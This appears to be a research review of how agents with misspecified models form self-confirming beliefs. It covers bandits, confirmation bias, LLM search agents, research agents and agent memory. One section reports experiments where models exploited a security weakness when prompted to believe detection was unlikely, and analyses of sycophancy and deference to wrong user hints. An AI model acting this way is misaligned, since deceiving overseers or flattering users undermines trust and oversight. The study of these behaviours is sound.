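In another example, an instructor praises good performances and criticises bad ones, without realising that an unusually good or bad performance is partly luck. Suppose each student's two performances are unrelated, and the instructor criticises everyone who starts below average. As a group, those students average 0.8 standard deviations below the mean the first time and match the mean the next time, so criticism appears to help. Praise appears to do harm for the same reason. The instructor then criticises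 some students who did well, and criticises more of them when the penalty for dishonest feedback is smaller.

A wrong model doesn't always lead to bad decisions. Esponda and Pouzo describe a worker who faces a tax rate that rises with income but believes each extra pound is taxed at the same rate. In equilibrium, this worker chooses the right amount of effort because the believed rate matches the true one around the income the worker earns. A worker who mistakes the average tax rate for the rate on extra income works too hard.

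Every problem in their framework has at least one Berk-Nash equilibrium. Behaviour may not settle down, but if it does, it settles on one of these equilibria.

### Three outcomes with two models

*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) analyses the simplest interesting case. An agent chooses between two arms and has two models of their rewards, each of which predicts that a different arm is better. It uses Thompson sampling, so it acts on each model with the probability it currently assigns to that model. The long-run result depends on which model the rewards from each arm support.

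Each pair in the table gives the average payoffs of arm 1 and arm 2. Single payoffs vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1. Model V always recommends arm 1, and model G always recommends arm 2.

| | Self-confirming | One model dominant | Self-defeating |
|---|---|---|---|
| True payoffs | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Model V | (1, 0) | (3, 2) | (3, 1) |
| Model G | (0, 2) | (−2, 5) | (1, 3) |
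| Arm 1's payoffs favour | V | V | G |
| Arm 2's payoffs favour | G | V | V |
| Long-run belief | V or G | V | Never settles |
| Long-run loss per round | 1 or 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the self-confirming case, each model is right about the arm it recommends and wrong about the other. An agent that settles on V pulls arm 1 forever and earns 1 a round, as V predicts. It could be earning 2, but its results give no evidence of this.

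Which model the agent settles on depends on its starting belief, the strength of the evidence from each arm and chance results in the early pulls. A pull of arm 1 adds 0.5 on average to the log-odds of V, while a pull of arm 2 subtracts 2. The two effects balance when the agent gives V a probability of 80 per cent, because it then pulls arm 1 four times as often as arm 2. Above that tipping point, belief tends to drift towards V, and below it towards G. An agent that starts from even odds is well below the tipping point, but a few results that happen to favour V can carry it over. Solving Dai and colleagues' equation numerically for this example gives about a one in four chance that the agent settles on V.

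(Their appendix uses the tipping point itself as the first model's chance of winning, which would be 80 per cent here. This conflicts with their main theorem, and it would also mean that stronger evidence for G made V more likely to win.)

In the dominant case, V predicts both arms better than G does, so the agent ends up believing V from any starting point that gives both models some probability. Dai and colleagues' summary table lists the loss in this case as zero, but that holds only if the winning model ranks the better arm first. In the example, V ranks arm 1 first, so the agent keeps pulling it, expecting 3 and receiving 1, even though arm 2 would yield 2, as V correctly predicts. The agent keeps believing V despite this error because G's prediction for arm 1 is even worse.

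In the self-defeating case, an agent that trusts V pulls arm 1 expecting 3 but gets 1 on average, as G predicted. A single typical pull lowers the probability of V from 50 to 12 per cent. The agent then mostly pulls arm 2, where G predicts 3 and V correctly predicts 1, so its belief shifts back towards V. Dai and colleagues prove that the agent's belief keeps moving between the two models however much data it collects, although the probability it gives each model averages one half over a long run.

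The agent loses nothing by wavering here, because both arms have the same payoff. It does lose when the payoffs differ. Dai and colleagues simulated a case where the true payoffs were −0.2 and −0.6, and the models were (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each pull of arm 1 then shifts the log-odds by 0.4 towards G, and each pull of arm 2 shifts them by 1.2 towards V. These shifts must cancel in the long run, so the agent pulls the better arm three-quarters of the time and loses an average of 0.1 a round indefinitely.

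The three outcomes also arise in pricing. Dai and colleagues consider a firm that is unsure how large its market is and certain of a wrong figure for how strongly customers react to price. If the firm overestimates their reaction, it eventually keeps to one price. If it underestimates their reaction, it may switch between a high and a low price forever. At the high price, sales are lower than both its small-market and large-market models predict, so the small-market model seems more likely and the firm lowers its price. At the low price, sales are higher than both models predict, so the large-market model seems more likely and the firm raises its price again. An outside observer might well conclude that the market keeps changing, even though only the firm's beliefs are changing.

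Which of the two models each arm's evidence favors depends on the truth and on the models themselves, so Thompson sampling isn't the cause of these outcomes. Dai and colleagues argue that the same broad pattern appears under any rule that uses the posterior and always gives each arm some chance of being chosen.

### When acting on a wrong belief makes it worse

In the self-confirming case, a wrong belief survives, and it can also grow. Dai and colleagues relate their work to an earlier paper, *Unrealistic expectations and misguided learning* (2018) by the economists Paul Heidhues, Botond Kőszegi and Philipp Strack, in which an overconfident agent's actions generate data that reinforce its mistaken beliefs.

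For example, suppose a manager's output equals the manager's own skill plus the team's skill, minus half the gap between the amount of work delegated and the team's skill. Both skills are actually 10, so the best plan is to delegate 10 units, which produces 20. But the manager is certain that their own skill is 12, and so blames any shortfall on the team. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the manager judges the team only by the latest result.

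| Round | Work delegated | Expected output | Actual output | New estimate of the team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 22 | 20 | 8.7 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 20.7 | 19.3 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 19.8 | 18.9 | 7.2 |
| Long run | 6 | 18 | 18 | 6 |

The first result is disappointing only because the manager expected too much. The manager then delegates less, which causes a real loss, and again takes the result as evidence of a weak team. An error of 2 about one skill leads to an error of 4 about the other. The process ends in a Berk-Nash equilibrium. Output there matches expectations exactly, so the manager has no reason to reconsider.

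An equally large error in the other direction does less damage. A manager who is certain their skill is 8 overrates the team and delegates too much, but then attributes the resulting loss to the team and lowers the estimate towards the truth. The estimate settles at 11.3, and the manager loses 0.7 units of output instead of 2.

### Applying the theory to language models

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Epistemic Traps* that some well-known faults of language models are equilibria of this kind. They treat the model as an agent that does its best given a flawed picture of the world. They conclude that safety depends on the agent's prior beliefs rather than the size of rewards, and that developers should therefore work on those beliefs more than on rewards.

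The first application is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. The agent can agree with the user or correct them, and each response has its own probability of winning approval. The agent's flaw is that it represents both probabilities with one number. If it thinks agreeing wins approval with probability θ, it must think correcting does so with probability 1 − θ.

Suppose agreeing wins approval 60 per cent of the time and correcting 90 per cent. An agent that always agrees learns that θ is 0.6 and infers that correcting would succeed only 40 per cent of the time, so it goes on agreeing. An agent that always corrects learns that θ is 0.1 and goes on correcting. Both habits are self-confirming. If the true chances are 20 and 40 per cent, the response the agent is using always makes the other look better, so it keeps switching. Honesty is the only lasting result when correcting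 succeeds more than half the time and agreeing less than half. An agent that could represent the two chances separately, and knew them, would be honest whenever correcting succeeded more often. Xu and colleagues apply the same mathematics to confident false statements, with fluency in place of agreement.

Their second application is deception. A deceptive act brings a large gain if it goes unnoticed and a large loss if someone catches it, while honesty brings a modest, certain payoff. Deception is worthwhile only if the chance of being caught is below

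(gain − honest payoff) / (gain − loss),

where the loss is a negative number. The agent can believe only chances within a fixed range. If the whole range lies below the threshold, the agent always deceives. If it cannot believe in a risk above 10 per cent and is actually caught 90 per cent of the time, its best-fitting belief is 10 per cent, and it carries on. If the whole range lies above the threshold, it never deceives, and so never finds out whether its fears are justified.

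### What the experiments found

Xu and colleagues tested both applications, without retraining, on six language models from 2024 and 2025 by four developers: Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. In each run, a model made 50 choices in a row, and before each one it was given a record of its last ten choices and their results.

In the sycophancy test, a simulated user made a false claim, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose whether to agree with the user or correct them. The prompt told the model to maximise a user satisfaction score and to look at the record to see what earned rewards. Xu and colleagues varied the chance of reward for each choice over a ten-by-ten grid, with ten runs at each point, and measured behaviour over the final fifth of each run.

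| Reward for agreeing | Reward for correcting | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely | Often | Almost always corrected |
| Often | Rarely | Almost always agreed |
| Often | Often | Varied widely between runs, some stuck on agreeing |
| Rarely | Rarely | Switched most often |

The pattern matches the theory, but simpler explanations also fit. One is a learner that repeats its last choice after a reward and changes it after a failure. If both choices succeed 90 per cent of the time, it switches in only one round out of ten, so over a short stretch it will look stuck on its last choice. If both succeed 20 per cent of the time, it switches in four rounds out of five. If only correcting is well rewarded, it mostly corrects. It does all this without any picture of the world, flawed or not. The results are evidence that the models don't behave like an agent that already knows all the rewards, which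 is the comparison Xu and colleagues draw, but they can't show that the models confused approval with agreement. Behaviour in this test also followed the chances of reward closely, which counts against the idea that rewards matter little.

The deception test is the main evidence for the claim about prior beliefs. In each round, a model could report a security weakness for 10 points or exploit it, gaining 100 points if undetected and losing 100 if caught. Exploiting has the higher expected score only if the risk of being caught is below 45 per cent. Xu and colleagues varied the true risk from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten and gave the models one of three system prompts, again with ten runs for each combination.

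- The overconfident prompt cast the model as a hacker testing the system's defences, who put the risk below 10 per cent. These models exploited the weakness nearly every time, even when the true risk was close to 100 per cent.
- The pessimistic prompt cast it as a cautious security researcher who put the risk above 90 per cent. These models almost never exploited the weakness, even when there was no risk.
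- The third prompt told the model to estimate the risk from its record, but to keep the estimate between 10 and 60 per cent. These models exploited less as the true risk rose, but often did not stop completely once it passed 45 per cent.

All six models behaved this way, but the prompts dictated the result. The overconfident prompt included the line "you rarely update this belief, even after failures", so a model that ignored its failures was following instructions. The roles may also have changed what the models were trying to achieve. The pessimistic prompt made safety the model's highest priority, which is a goal rather than an estimate of risk. The third group may have failed to stop because, after ten safe reports in a row, no record of having been caught remained in view.

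The test never changed the payoffs, so it cannot support the comparison with rewards. Payoffs should matter under Xu and colleagues' own formula. If the penalty were 1,900 points instead of 100, the threshold would fall from 45 per cent to 90/2,000, or 4.5 per cent. An agent that could believe in a risk of up to 10 per cent would then learn from being caught repeatedly that exploiting was not worthwhile, and stop.

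The experiments show only that a fixed belief written into a system prompt can outweigh a run of contrary results, at least in a simple game and with these models. This has some practical importance because developers often put assumptions into an agent's instructions. The experiments don't show whether beliefs that a model acquires in training are equally hard to override.

### What helps, and where it stops helping

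Exploration is less reliable here than it was for learners whose hypotheses included the truth. Suppose the agent that settled on V in the self-confirming case now chooses an arm at random in 5 per cent of rounds. Over 1,000 rounds it pulls arm 1 about 975 times, which adds 488 to the log-odds of V, and arm 2 about 25 times, which subtracts 50. The agent becomes more confident in V even though it sees arm 2 pay 2 on average and V predicts an average of zero. This happens because Bayes' rule only compares V with G, and G is a bad fit for the results from arm 1, which are far more numerous. To overturn V, the agent would have to pull arm 2 in more than a fifth of rounds.

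The agent or its overseer can use the same data better by checking whether the favoured model fits at all for each action separately, rather than which model fits best overall. After four pulls of arm 2 with an average payoff of 2, V's prediction of zero is already four standard errors too low. The monopolist's error is also clear at the high price, where it sells 2 units instead of the predicted 6.7, although total revenue looks perfect.

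Data that can expose the model's error must come from actions the agent doesn't favour. The overconfident manager's final model predicts output correctly as long as the manager delegates 6 units. If the manager delegated 10 again, the model would predict 16 and the team would produce 20. But an agent left to choose takes such actions less and less often as it grows more certain, so somebody may have to order the trial and accept any loss it causes. The check may not be worth running where the action could do lasting harm. A failed check also doesn't identify which part of the model is wrong. The manager could respond to the unexpected output of 20 by revising the estimate of the team again, without questioning the figure of 12.

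To correct the belief, the agent needs a richer set of hypotheses. Suppose the agent in the self-confirming case also considers a third model, W, which has the true payoffs of 1 and 2. V and W make the same prediction for arm 1, so pulling that arm never changes the odds between them. An agent using Thompson sampling therefore keeps sampling W, and each time it does, it pulls arm 2 and finds evidence against V. It eventually settles on arm 2.

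Under the greedy rule, the extra hypothesis may not help. An agent that gives V a probability of 90 per cent and W 10 per cent expects only 0.2 from arm 2, so it never tries that arm. The agent needs some exploration as well as the right hypothesis.

Adding more hypotheses helps less if none of them is close to the truth. Dai and colleagues show that an agent can waver among all its hypotheses forever only if there is a balance point where the evidence for and against each one cancels out. If the direction of the evidence is random, the chance that such a point exists is one half with two hypotheses and 1 in 512 with ten. Agents with many hypotheses will therefore usually discard most and settle on one or a few, which may all be false. The designer also has to think of a true or nearly true hypothesis before adding it, which is easy with two arms but much harder when an agent is investigating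 a real fault in a large system.

Xu and colleagues recommend narrowing the agent's beliefs instead, so that it cannot represent a risk low enough to make deception worthwhile. They suggest using a separate risk-assessment module whose estimates cannot fall below a set minimum, adding more examples of failure and caution to the training data, or removing the parts of a network that represent low risk. They tested only prompts. The approach deliberately creates a belief that experience cannot correct, which may be acceptable for an action the agent should never take. For an ordinary choice, such as whether to inspect login, it would build in the mistake that the auditor made by accident.

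## Do today's AI agents look for evidence that confirms their beliefs?

Some AI agents do, depending on the model and the task, though testing what one expects is not always a mistake. Psychologists have studied this habit in people since 1960, and recent experiments on language models use the same methods and have led to the same disagreements.

### The 2-4-6 task

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. The students tried to discover the rule by writing down more sets of three numbers, with their reasons, and Wason told them whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident of it.

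The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Students often guessed something narrower, such as numbers that go up in twos, and tested sets like 8, 10, 12. Every set that goes up in twos also fits the true rule, so a student who tested only such sets would hear "yes" every time. Only a set that didn't fit the guess, such as 2, 4, 7, could show that the guess was wrong.

In Wason's experiment, six students got the rule right on their first announcement. They had tried eight sets on average, with an average of 1.79 sets that contradicted their stated ideas for every set that agreed with them. The 22 students whose first announcement was wrong had tried fewer than four sets on average, with 0.24 contradicting sets for every one that agreed. Even after Wason told students that their rule was wrong, the next set they tried still fitted it more than half the time. Three students announced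 the same rule again in different words.

### When it makes sense to test what you expect

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, objected that the students' method was often a good one. They called it a positive test strategy, which means testing cases you expect to have the property of interest. Whether such a test can expose an error depends on how the guess relates to the truth. Suppose the guess is "numbers that go up in twos".

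| True rule | The guess is | Sets that can expose the error |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | Too narrow | Only sets that break the guess, such as 2, 4, 7 |
| Consecutive even numbers | Too broad | Only sets that fit the guess, such as 1, 3, 5 |
| Three even numbers | Partly right | Both kinds, such as 1, 3, 5 and 4, 6, 2 |

Wason deliberately chose a rule that made most guesses too narrow. Outside the laboratory, people don't usually know whether their guess is too narrow or too broad. Klayman and Ha showed that in this situation, positive tests are more likely than negative ones to reveal a wrong guess if the property is fairly rare and the guess picks out about the right number of cases.

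Suppose 100 of 1,000 files contain a defect, and the auditor's theory is that they are the 100 files one contractor wrote. In fact, only 60 of the contractor's files are defective, so opening one of them has a 40 per cent chance of contradicting the theory. The other 40 defective files are among the remaining 900, so opening one of those has only a 4.4 per cent chance. A positive test, which here means opening a file the theory says is defective, is therefore nine times as likely to expose an error as opening a file the theory says is clean. In general, this ratio is (1 − p)/p, where p is the share of all cases that have the property, provided the theory picks out the right number of cases.

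An agent's preference for tests that fit its current guess is weak evidence of bias. The preference does harm when those tests would give the same result whether the guess was right or wrong.

### The same game with language models

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, adapted Wason's task for language models. Each game starts with three numbers that fit four different rules, including the hidden one. For example, 79, 43 and 31 are all prime, all positive and in descending order. The model states its guess, tests a new set of three numbers and learns whether they fit the hidden rule. It repeats this 45 times and succeeds if it states the right rule at any point. The researchers also calculated Wason's ratio, which compares the number of tests that contradicted the model's latest guess with the number that fitted it.

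The results list eleven models, but three Qwen3 models appear twice, once with reasoning switched on and once with it off. The eight distinct models, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025 or earlier. With plain instructions, success ranged from 6 per cent for the smallest Qwen3 model without reasoning to 73 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Extra prompting raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's success to 78 per cent. The ratio ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, and a ratio below one means that a model mostly tested sets that fitted its guess.

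Reasoning made the Qwen3 models more successful but did not reduce this preference.

| Model | Success without / with reasoning | Ratio without / with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% / 21% | 0.35 / 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% / 34% | 0.72 / 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% / 41% | 0.50 / 0.14 |

These models did not do worse with reasoning, so their success did not depend mainly on contradicting their own guesses. Reasoning presumably helped them think of better rules. Among models in the same mode, though, those with a higher ratio were more successful.

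Jhaveri and colleagues answer Klayman and Ha's objection by saying that their hidden rules are generally broad. But three of the sixteen rules in their test set are narrow. They require all primes, all cubes or all numbers ending in 1, and far fewer than 1 per cent of possible sets satisfy any of them. If the rule is "all end in 1" and the model guesses "descending", testing 9, 6, 3 fits the guess but still shows that it is wrong. With plain instructions, all six models in reasoning mode did best on the category that includes these three rules. Klayman and Ha's argument would predict this, although such rules may simply be easier to think of.

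### Changing how models test

Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two prompts based on studies of people. In "Think-in-Opposites", they told the model to pick a feature of the example and test a set with the opposite feature. In "Dual-Goal", they asked it for two rules, one for sets called DAX, which fit the hidden rule, and one for sets called MED, which don't. According to Klayman and Ha, people given the Dual-Goal version made even fewer tests that they expected to fail, but did better because they ran positive tests of both rules.

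The headline rise in average success with the prompts, from 42 to 56 per cent, matches only the results for the six models in reasoning mode. For the five models not in reasoning mode, Think-in-Opposites raised average success from 19 to 25 per cent, but Dual-Goal lowered it to 13 per cent. Keeping track of two rules may be too much for a model that answers immediately.

Testing against a guess did not always help either. In a shorter version of the game, Jhaveri and colleagues gave three Qwen3 models a list of possible rules and told them that all the rules were equally likely. Think-in-Opposites raised Qwen3-14B's ratio from 0.87 to 1.91, but the model's success rate stayed at 79 per cent.

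They also used distillation to train models to test this way without the prompt. They recorded the tests that a model proposed under Think-in-Opposites, then trained a model to produce the same tests from the plain instructions. Qwen3-32B rose from 41 to 64 per cent when trained on its own prompted output, and Qwen3-8B rose from 21 to 59 per cent when trained on the larger model's prompted output. Part of the smaller model's gain came from imitating a larger model, since it reached 44 per cent when trained on the larger model's output without the special prompt.

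The improvement carried over to other tasks only in some cases. In one task, the model has to work out which objects switch on a machine and whether the machine needs one of them or all of them. The trained Qwen3-32B rose from 57 to 77 per cent on this task, but the trained 8B models showed no clear gain. On two sets of hard mathematics problems, with up to five retries after a wrong answer, Qwen3-8B improved from 33 to 60 per cent on one set and from 30 to 40 per cent on the other, while Qwen3-32B's gains were too small to distinguish from chance.

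### What a wrong hint does to a search

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) used a task closer to looking through documents than a number game is. They built 1,000 small fictional worlds, each with a question, such as who wrote the invented Tannerholt Meridian Tables, and 19 to 29 documents, most of them only a sentence or two long. The agent can search by keyword, which returns up to three titles with snippets, or open a document to read it in full. A model can't answer from memory because the names are made up. Xiao and Yu also know which answer each document supports because their program generated the documents.

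In the experiment on confirmation bias, three records from the time name the right author and three later ones name somebody else. The agent has eight tool calls. Some agents receive only the question. For others, the user also names the wrong author as the likely answer, says they aren't sure, and asks the agent to check. The records naming the right author are then the counter-evidence. Xiao and Yu recorded whether any of these records appeared in the search results, whether the agent opened any, and whether its final answer was right.

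This comparison leaves out Claude Fable 5, one of the ten models tested, because it returned too many empty responses. The table gives the change in percentage points when the user supplied the wrong hint.

| Model | Correct answers | Counter-evidence in results | Counter-evidence opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −43.5 | −55.5 | −55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −42.0 | −41.0 | −42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | −34.0 | −9.5 | −32.5 |
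| MiniMax M2.5 | −21.5 | −0.5 | −7.0 |
| GLM-5 | −21.2 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −15.2 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +1.0 | 0 | +1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +2.0 | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +2.0 | +2.0 | +0.5 |

The changes for Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 are small enough to be due to chance. The data for Opus 5 and Sonnet 4.6 are precise enough to make a loss of five points or more unlikely.

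The other models failed at different stages. GPT-5.6 Sol's searches turned up counter-evidence in about 76 per cent of trials without the hint, but in only 35 per cent with it. In the 66 trials where Sol opened counter-evidence despite the hint, it never gave the user's wrong answer. It failed by searching for the wrong things, which is confirmation bias in the narrow sense. Qwen3-Next usually had the counter-evidence in its results but often didn't open it.

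MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and Haiku 4.5 usually opened the counter-evidence, but the hint still made them more likely to give the wrong answer. In trials where MiniMax had opened counter-evidence, it gave the wrong author's name 23 per cent of the time without the hint and 45 per cent with it. For GLM-5, the figure rose from 1 to 25 per cent. This looks more like biased reading of evidence the models had already found than a failure to look for it, and it isn't clear that having them find more documents would help.

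### Was it really confirmation bias?

The hint came from a user, so a model may have followed it out of deference rather than because it believed it. Xiao and Yu say that the results could reflect confirmation bias, trust in the user or sycophancy. They also tried asking the agent to state its own hypothesis before searching. Accuracy then changed by between −6 and +9.5 points, and the only statistically clear change was an improvement, for GLM-5. But nobody can have a well-founded opinion about the author of an invented book, so this says little about beliefs that a model holds firmly. (The fixed beliefs in *Epistemic Traps* also came from a prompt.)

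Relying on a user's hint can be reasonable. When the user suggested the right author, accuracy rose by 2 to 30.5 points, and GPT-5.6 Luna gained the most. By these figures, hints would improve Luna's accuracy overall if users were right more than about 59 per cent of the time.

The search tool is another possible explanation. It matches keywords, and a model checking whether Maren Corvane wrote the book will search for "Maren Corvane". With the wrong hint, the share of queries that contained the suggested name rose from 14 to 79 per cent for Luna and from 15 to 68 per cent for Sol. Such queries make the tool more likely to return documents that mention the wrong author. They are positive tests, and because false documents support the guess, they rarely expose the error. Xiao and Yu can't separate a preference for confirming evidence from this effect of wording, and a search engine that matched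 meaning might have returned evidence both for and against the guess.

### Telling the agent to look for counter-evidence

Xiao and Yu gave six of the models an extra instruction to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis before answering. The next table shows the instruction's effect when the user had given a wrong hint.

| Model | Correct answers | Counter-evidence opened |
|---|---|---|
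| GPT-5.6 Sol | +40.0 | +39.5 |
| GLM-5 | +30.1 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +30.0 | +34.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +23.0 | +22.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | +0.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −10.5 | +7.0 |

With the instruction, Sol recovered nearly everything it had lost because of the hint. GLM-5 gained more than it had lost, even though it opened hardly any more counter-evidence, so the instruction must have changed how it used what it read. MiniMax opened more counter-evidence but gave fewer correct answers, possibly because an agent whose leading hypothesis is already right will look for reasons to abandon it, which is risky if it weighs documents badly.

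A milder instruction, to open at least one source for each candidate, improved Sol's results by 21 points and Luna's by 16.5. It made no clear difference to Qwen3-Next and lowered MiniMax's results by 12.5 points. Xiao and Yu describe these trials as exploratory. People running agents would do better to measure whether answers improve than to count the opposing documents an agent opens, because that count would have made MiniMax look better.

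### The order of results and the pull of a dead end

In Xiao and Yu's test of result order, the first search always returned the same three documents: one supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one about something else. Only the order of the first two changed, and no user suggested an answer. The agent had three tool calls in all, so after one search it could open at most two documents.

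Putting the wrong document first made nine of the ten models more likely to adopt the wrong answer. The increase ranged from 7.6 percentage points for GLM-5 to 66 for MiniMax. The data for the tenth model, Fable 5, were too incomplete to tell. Opus 5 had withstood the wrong hint, but here its increase was 26 points. In the 58 trials where it saw the wrong document first and still opened the right one, it never chose the wrong answer. All its mistakes came in the other 142, where it stopped before opening the right document and chose the wrong answer 43 per cent of the time.

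When Xiao and Yu put the full text of all the evidence in the prompt, order had no detectable effect on any model except Qwen3-Next. This suggests that order matters mainly when an agent has to decide what to open, though the comparison isn't exact because the agents given the full text also had more to read and no limited budget.

Another experiment tested whether agents stick with a failing line of enquiry. Xiao and Yu started the agent with a record of ten searches that followed a false trail, then gave it 12 tool calls of its own. For comparison, they gave other agents an equally long record of irrelevant searches. They measured whether the agent's own searches ever returned mostly documents from the trail that led to the answer.

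With no record of earlier searches, every model found the right trail in every trial. Qwen3-Next found it 87 per cent of the time when the record showed ten irrelevant searches, but only 23.5 per cent of the time when it showed ten dead-end searches. For seven other models, the rate was 4 to 17 percentage points lower with the dead-end record than with the irrelevant one, and MiniMax was not affected. Whether the record described the work as the agent's own or somebody else's made no detectable difference. People are thought to persist with a failing plan partly because they feel responsible for it, but this apparently doesn't explain the models' behaviour. The failed searches probably prompted more searches of the same kind.

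All of this is biased search within a single task. Each trial ends after at most a dozen tool calls, and the next begins with no memory of it, so a wrong answer in one trial doesn't affect what the agent looks at in the next. A self-confirming loop can last only if the mistaken belief carries over into later choices, for example through saved notes or a long run of decisions in the same setting.

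### Do language models explore enough?

Bandit problems require a series of decisions. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) describes a general tendency among language models to default to greedy choices. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), which tested older models such as GPT-4, found that they often settled early on a worse arm unless the prompt told them to explore.

In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) showed that an arm's name alone can stop a model exploring. Their models chose repeatedly among three arms with average payoffs of 75, 50 and 25. In the version described here, each arm's payoff never varied, so trying each arm once would have revealed the best one. They scored each model from 0, for always choosing the best arm, to 1, for always choosing the worst. The optimistic rule UCB1 scored 0.15.

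Qwen3-32B scored 0.16 when the arms had random strings for names and 0.79 when the worst arm was called "Highest" and the best "Lowest". In a version about recommending clothes, OLMo-3.1-32B scored 1.00 with these misleading names, recommending the worst item every time. Misleading names mostly didn't sway Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, although it scored 0.56 when the clothing names themselves were misleading.

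This is a complete self-confirming loop, at least while the game lasts. The model forms a belief from the name, chooses an arm based on that belief, and can't learn from a payoff of 25 that another arm pays 75. Austin and colleagues also found that models explored much more when every payoff was lowered by 100, to −25, −50 and −75, even though the gaps between the arms stayed the same. The models apparently treat a negative payoff, but not a low positive one, as a reason to try another arm.

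Other tasks give a model more chances to notice that it is stuck. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) asked models to find the highest point of a hidden curve with many moderate peaks and one tall, narrow one. Models often found a moderate peak early and spent most of their remaining queries around it. A program a few lines long did better by spreading 80 per cent of its queries across the whole range and using the rest near the best point found. GPT-5 reached 90 per cent of the program's score with 36 queries and 75 per cent with 48, so more queries did not help it on this curve.

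JafariRaviz and colleagues built these traps on purpose, so the results don't show how often real tasks contain them. As a remedy, they divided the same number of queries among several separate runs, each starting with no early success to stay close to, and kept the best result. This improved the models' scores, even though they had proved that it cannot beat a single searcher that uses its queries optimally.

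Newer and more capable models still miss evidence in harder settings. *RoboQuest* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on robot tasks where the agent must find hidden information by searching, inspecting and testing. The models failed most episodes, although they could reliably perform the physical actions once they had that information. Most failures came from errors in exploration and decisions, and in some cases the agent never looked for the evidence it needed.

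How often an agent's failures begin with a poor choice of search direction depends heavily on the task. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) sorted the failures of web-research agents by the first mistake the agent could not recover from. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, about 78 per cent of failures began with a poor search direction. On GAIA, a broader test of AI assistants, only about 6 per cent did, and more failures began when the agent put its findings together.

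### How research agents choose the next experiment

An agent that does research over days or weeks has more opportunity to form a lasting self-confirming loop, because each result influences what it tries next. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that in pilot runs, agents often explored too little and committed to an approach too quickly. The researchers therefore required a minimum time for early exploration, but they still report that agents committed too early to unpromising approaches.

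Many systems use a simple rule to decide which changes to keep. The agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) makes one change at a time to a neural network's design and compares the result with the best design so far. If the new design is better, the next experiment starts from it; otherwise, the agent undoes the change. The agent logs every attempt and reads the log before proposing the next one.

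This rule is close to the greedy rule and can fail in similar ways. Suppose a change improves a score by half a point, but the measured difference between two runs varies with a standard deviation of one point. An agent that makes a single comparison will reject the change 31 per cent of the time. It will then log the change as a failure, and if it trusts its log, it may never try the idea again. The rule also misses pairs of changes that work only together. If each makes the score worse on its own, the agent undoes one before it tries the other. As with the superstition about the river, the agent would have to go two steps beyond its normal behaviour to discover the mistake.

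*An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) argues that without outside direction, such loops tend to end up making small refinements to the current best design. Its solution is to refer each decision about direction to a program that represents one researcher's judgement. This brings in an outside view but also makes the search subject to that researcher's blind spots.

Other systems choose experiments based on how much they might learn from them. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) asks a language model how likely a hypothesis is, runs an experiment on real data, then asks again after showing it the results. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) explains that the system rewards lines of enquiry that change the model's belief the most. An agent that followed this rule would have no reason to keep repeating experiments whose results it could predict. But the same model judges how far its belief has moved.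 If it explains away a result that contradicts its belief, its estimate changes little, and the search gets little reward for pursuing a question on which the model is wrong.

*LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) keeps several rival hypotheses and chooses experiments on which their predictions disagree. The results can therefore distinguish between the hypotheses, whereas the seller's favourite price could not distinguish between two patterns of demand. Once its confidence in one hypothesis passes a set threshold, however, the system stops comparing rivals and starts refining that hypothesis. If the threshold is too low and a false hypothesis does well in the first few experiments, the agent will choose its later experiments to refine that false hypothesis.

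## How do memory and training preserve mistaken beliefs, and what can trainers change?

In Xiao and Yu's search experiments, a wrong answer did not affect later trials, because each one started with an empty memory. But many agents in daily use save notes and read them back in later tasks, and developers train new versions on records of what earlier versions did. A mistaken conclusion can survive in those notes or training records. It can also survive when a model treats its own past choices as evidence about the world.

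### Notes that outlive their evidence

Suppose the auditor finds one defect in 20 login files and saves a note for its next session. If the note includes those counts, a later session using a uniform prior would still see a 36 per cent chance that login's defect rate is above 10 per cent. If the note reads only "login is clean", the later session can't recover that uncertainty. The agent then inspects billing and may save the same conclusion about login again in different words, without opening another login file. After three such sessions, its memory holds four notes that agree. If the agent mistook them for four separate samples, with 4 defects in 80 files, it would put the chance of a defect rate above 10 per cent at 8 per cent.

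In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how often agents save a doubtful claim and rely on it later. A scripted user made the claim in a first chat. A second chat began with no history, so the claim could carry over only through notes the agent had decided to write. In one task, the user insisted that throwing belongings away is never right and called the alternative "Sentimental Archiving". The agent saved this as a preference. When the user later asked for a decluttering guide for a client, the agent advised the client to catalogue every item.

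Mao and colleagues ran 1,600 such tasks on each of 16 models in two agent frameworks. The table shows how often answers in the second chat relied on the claim.

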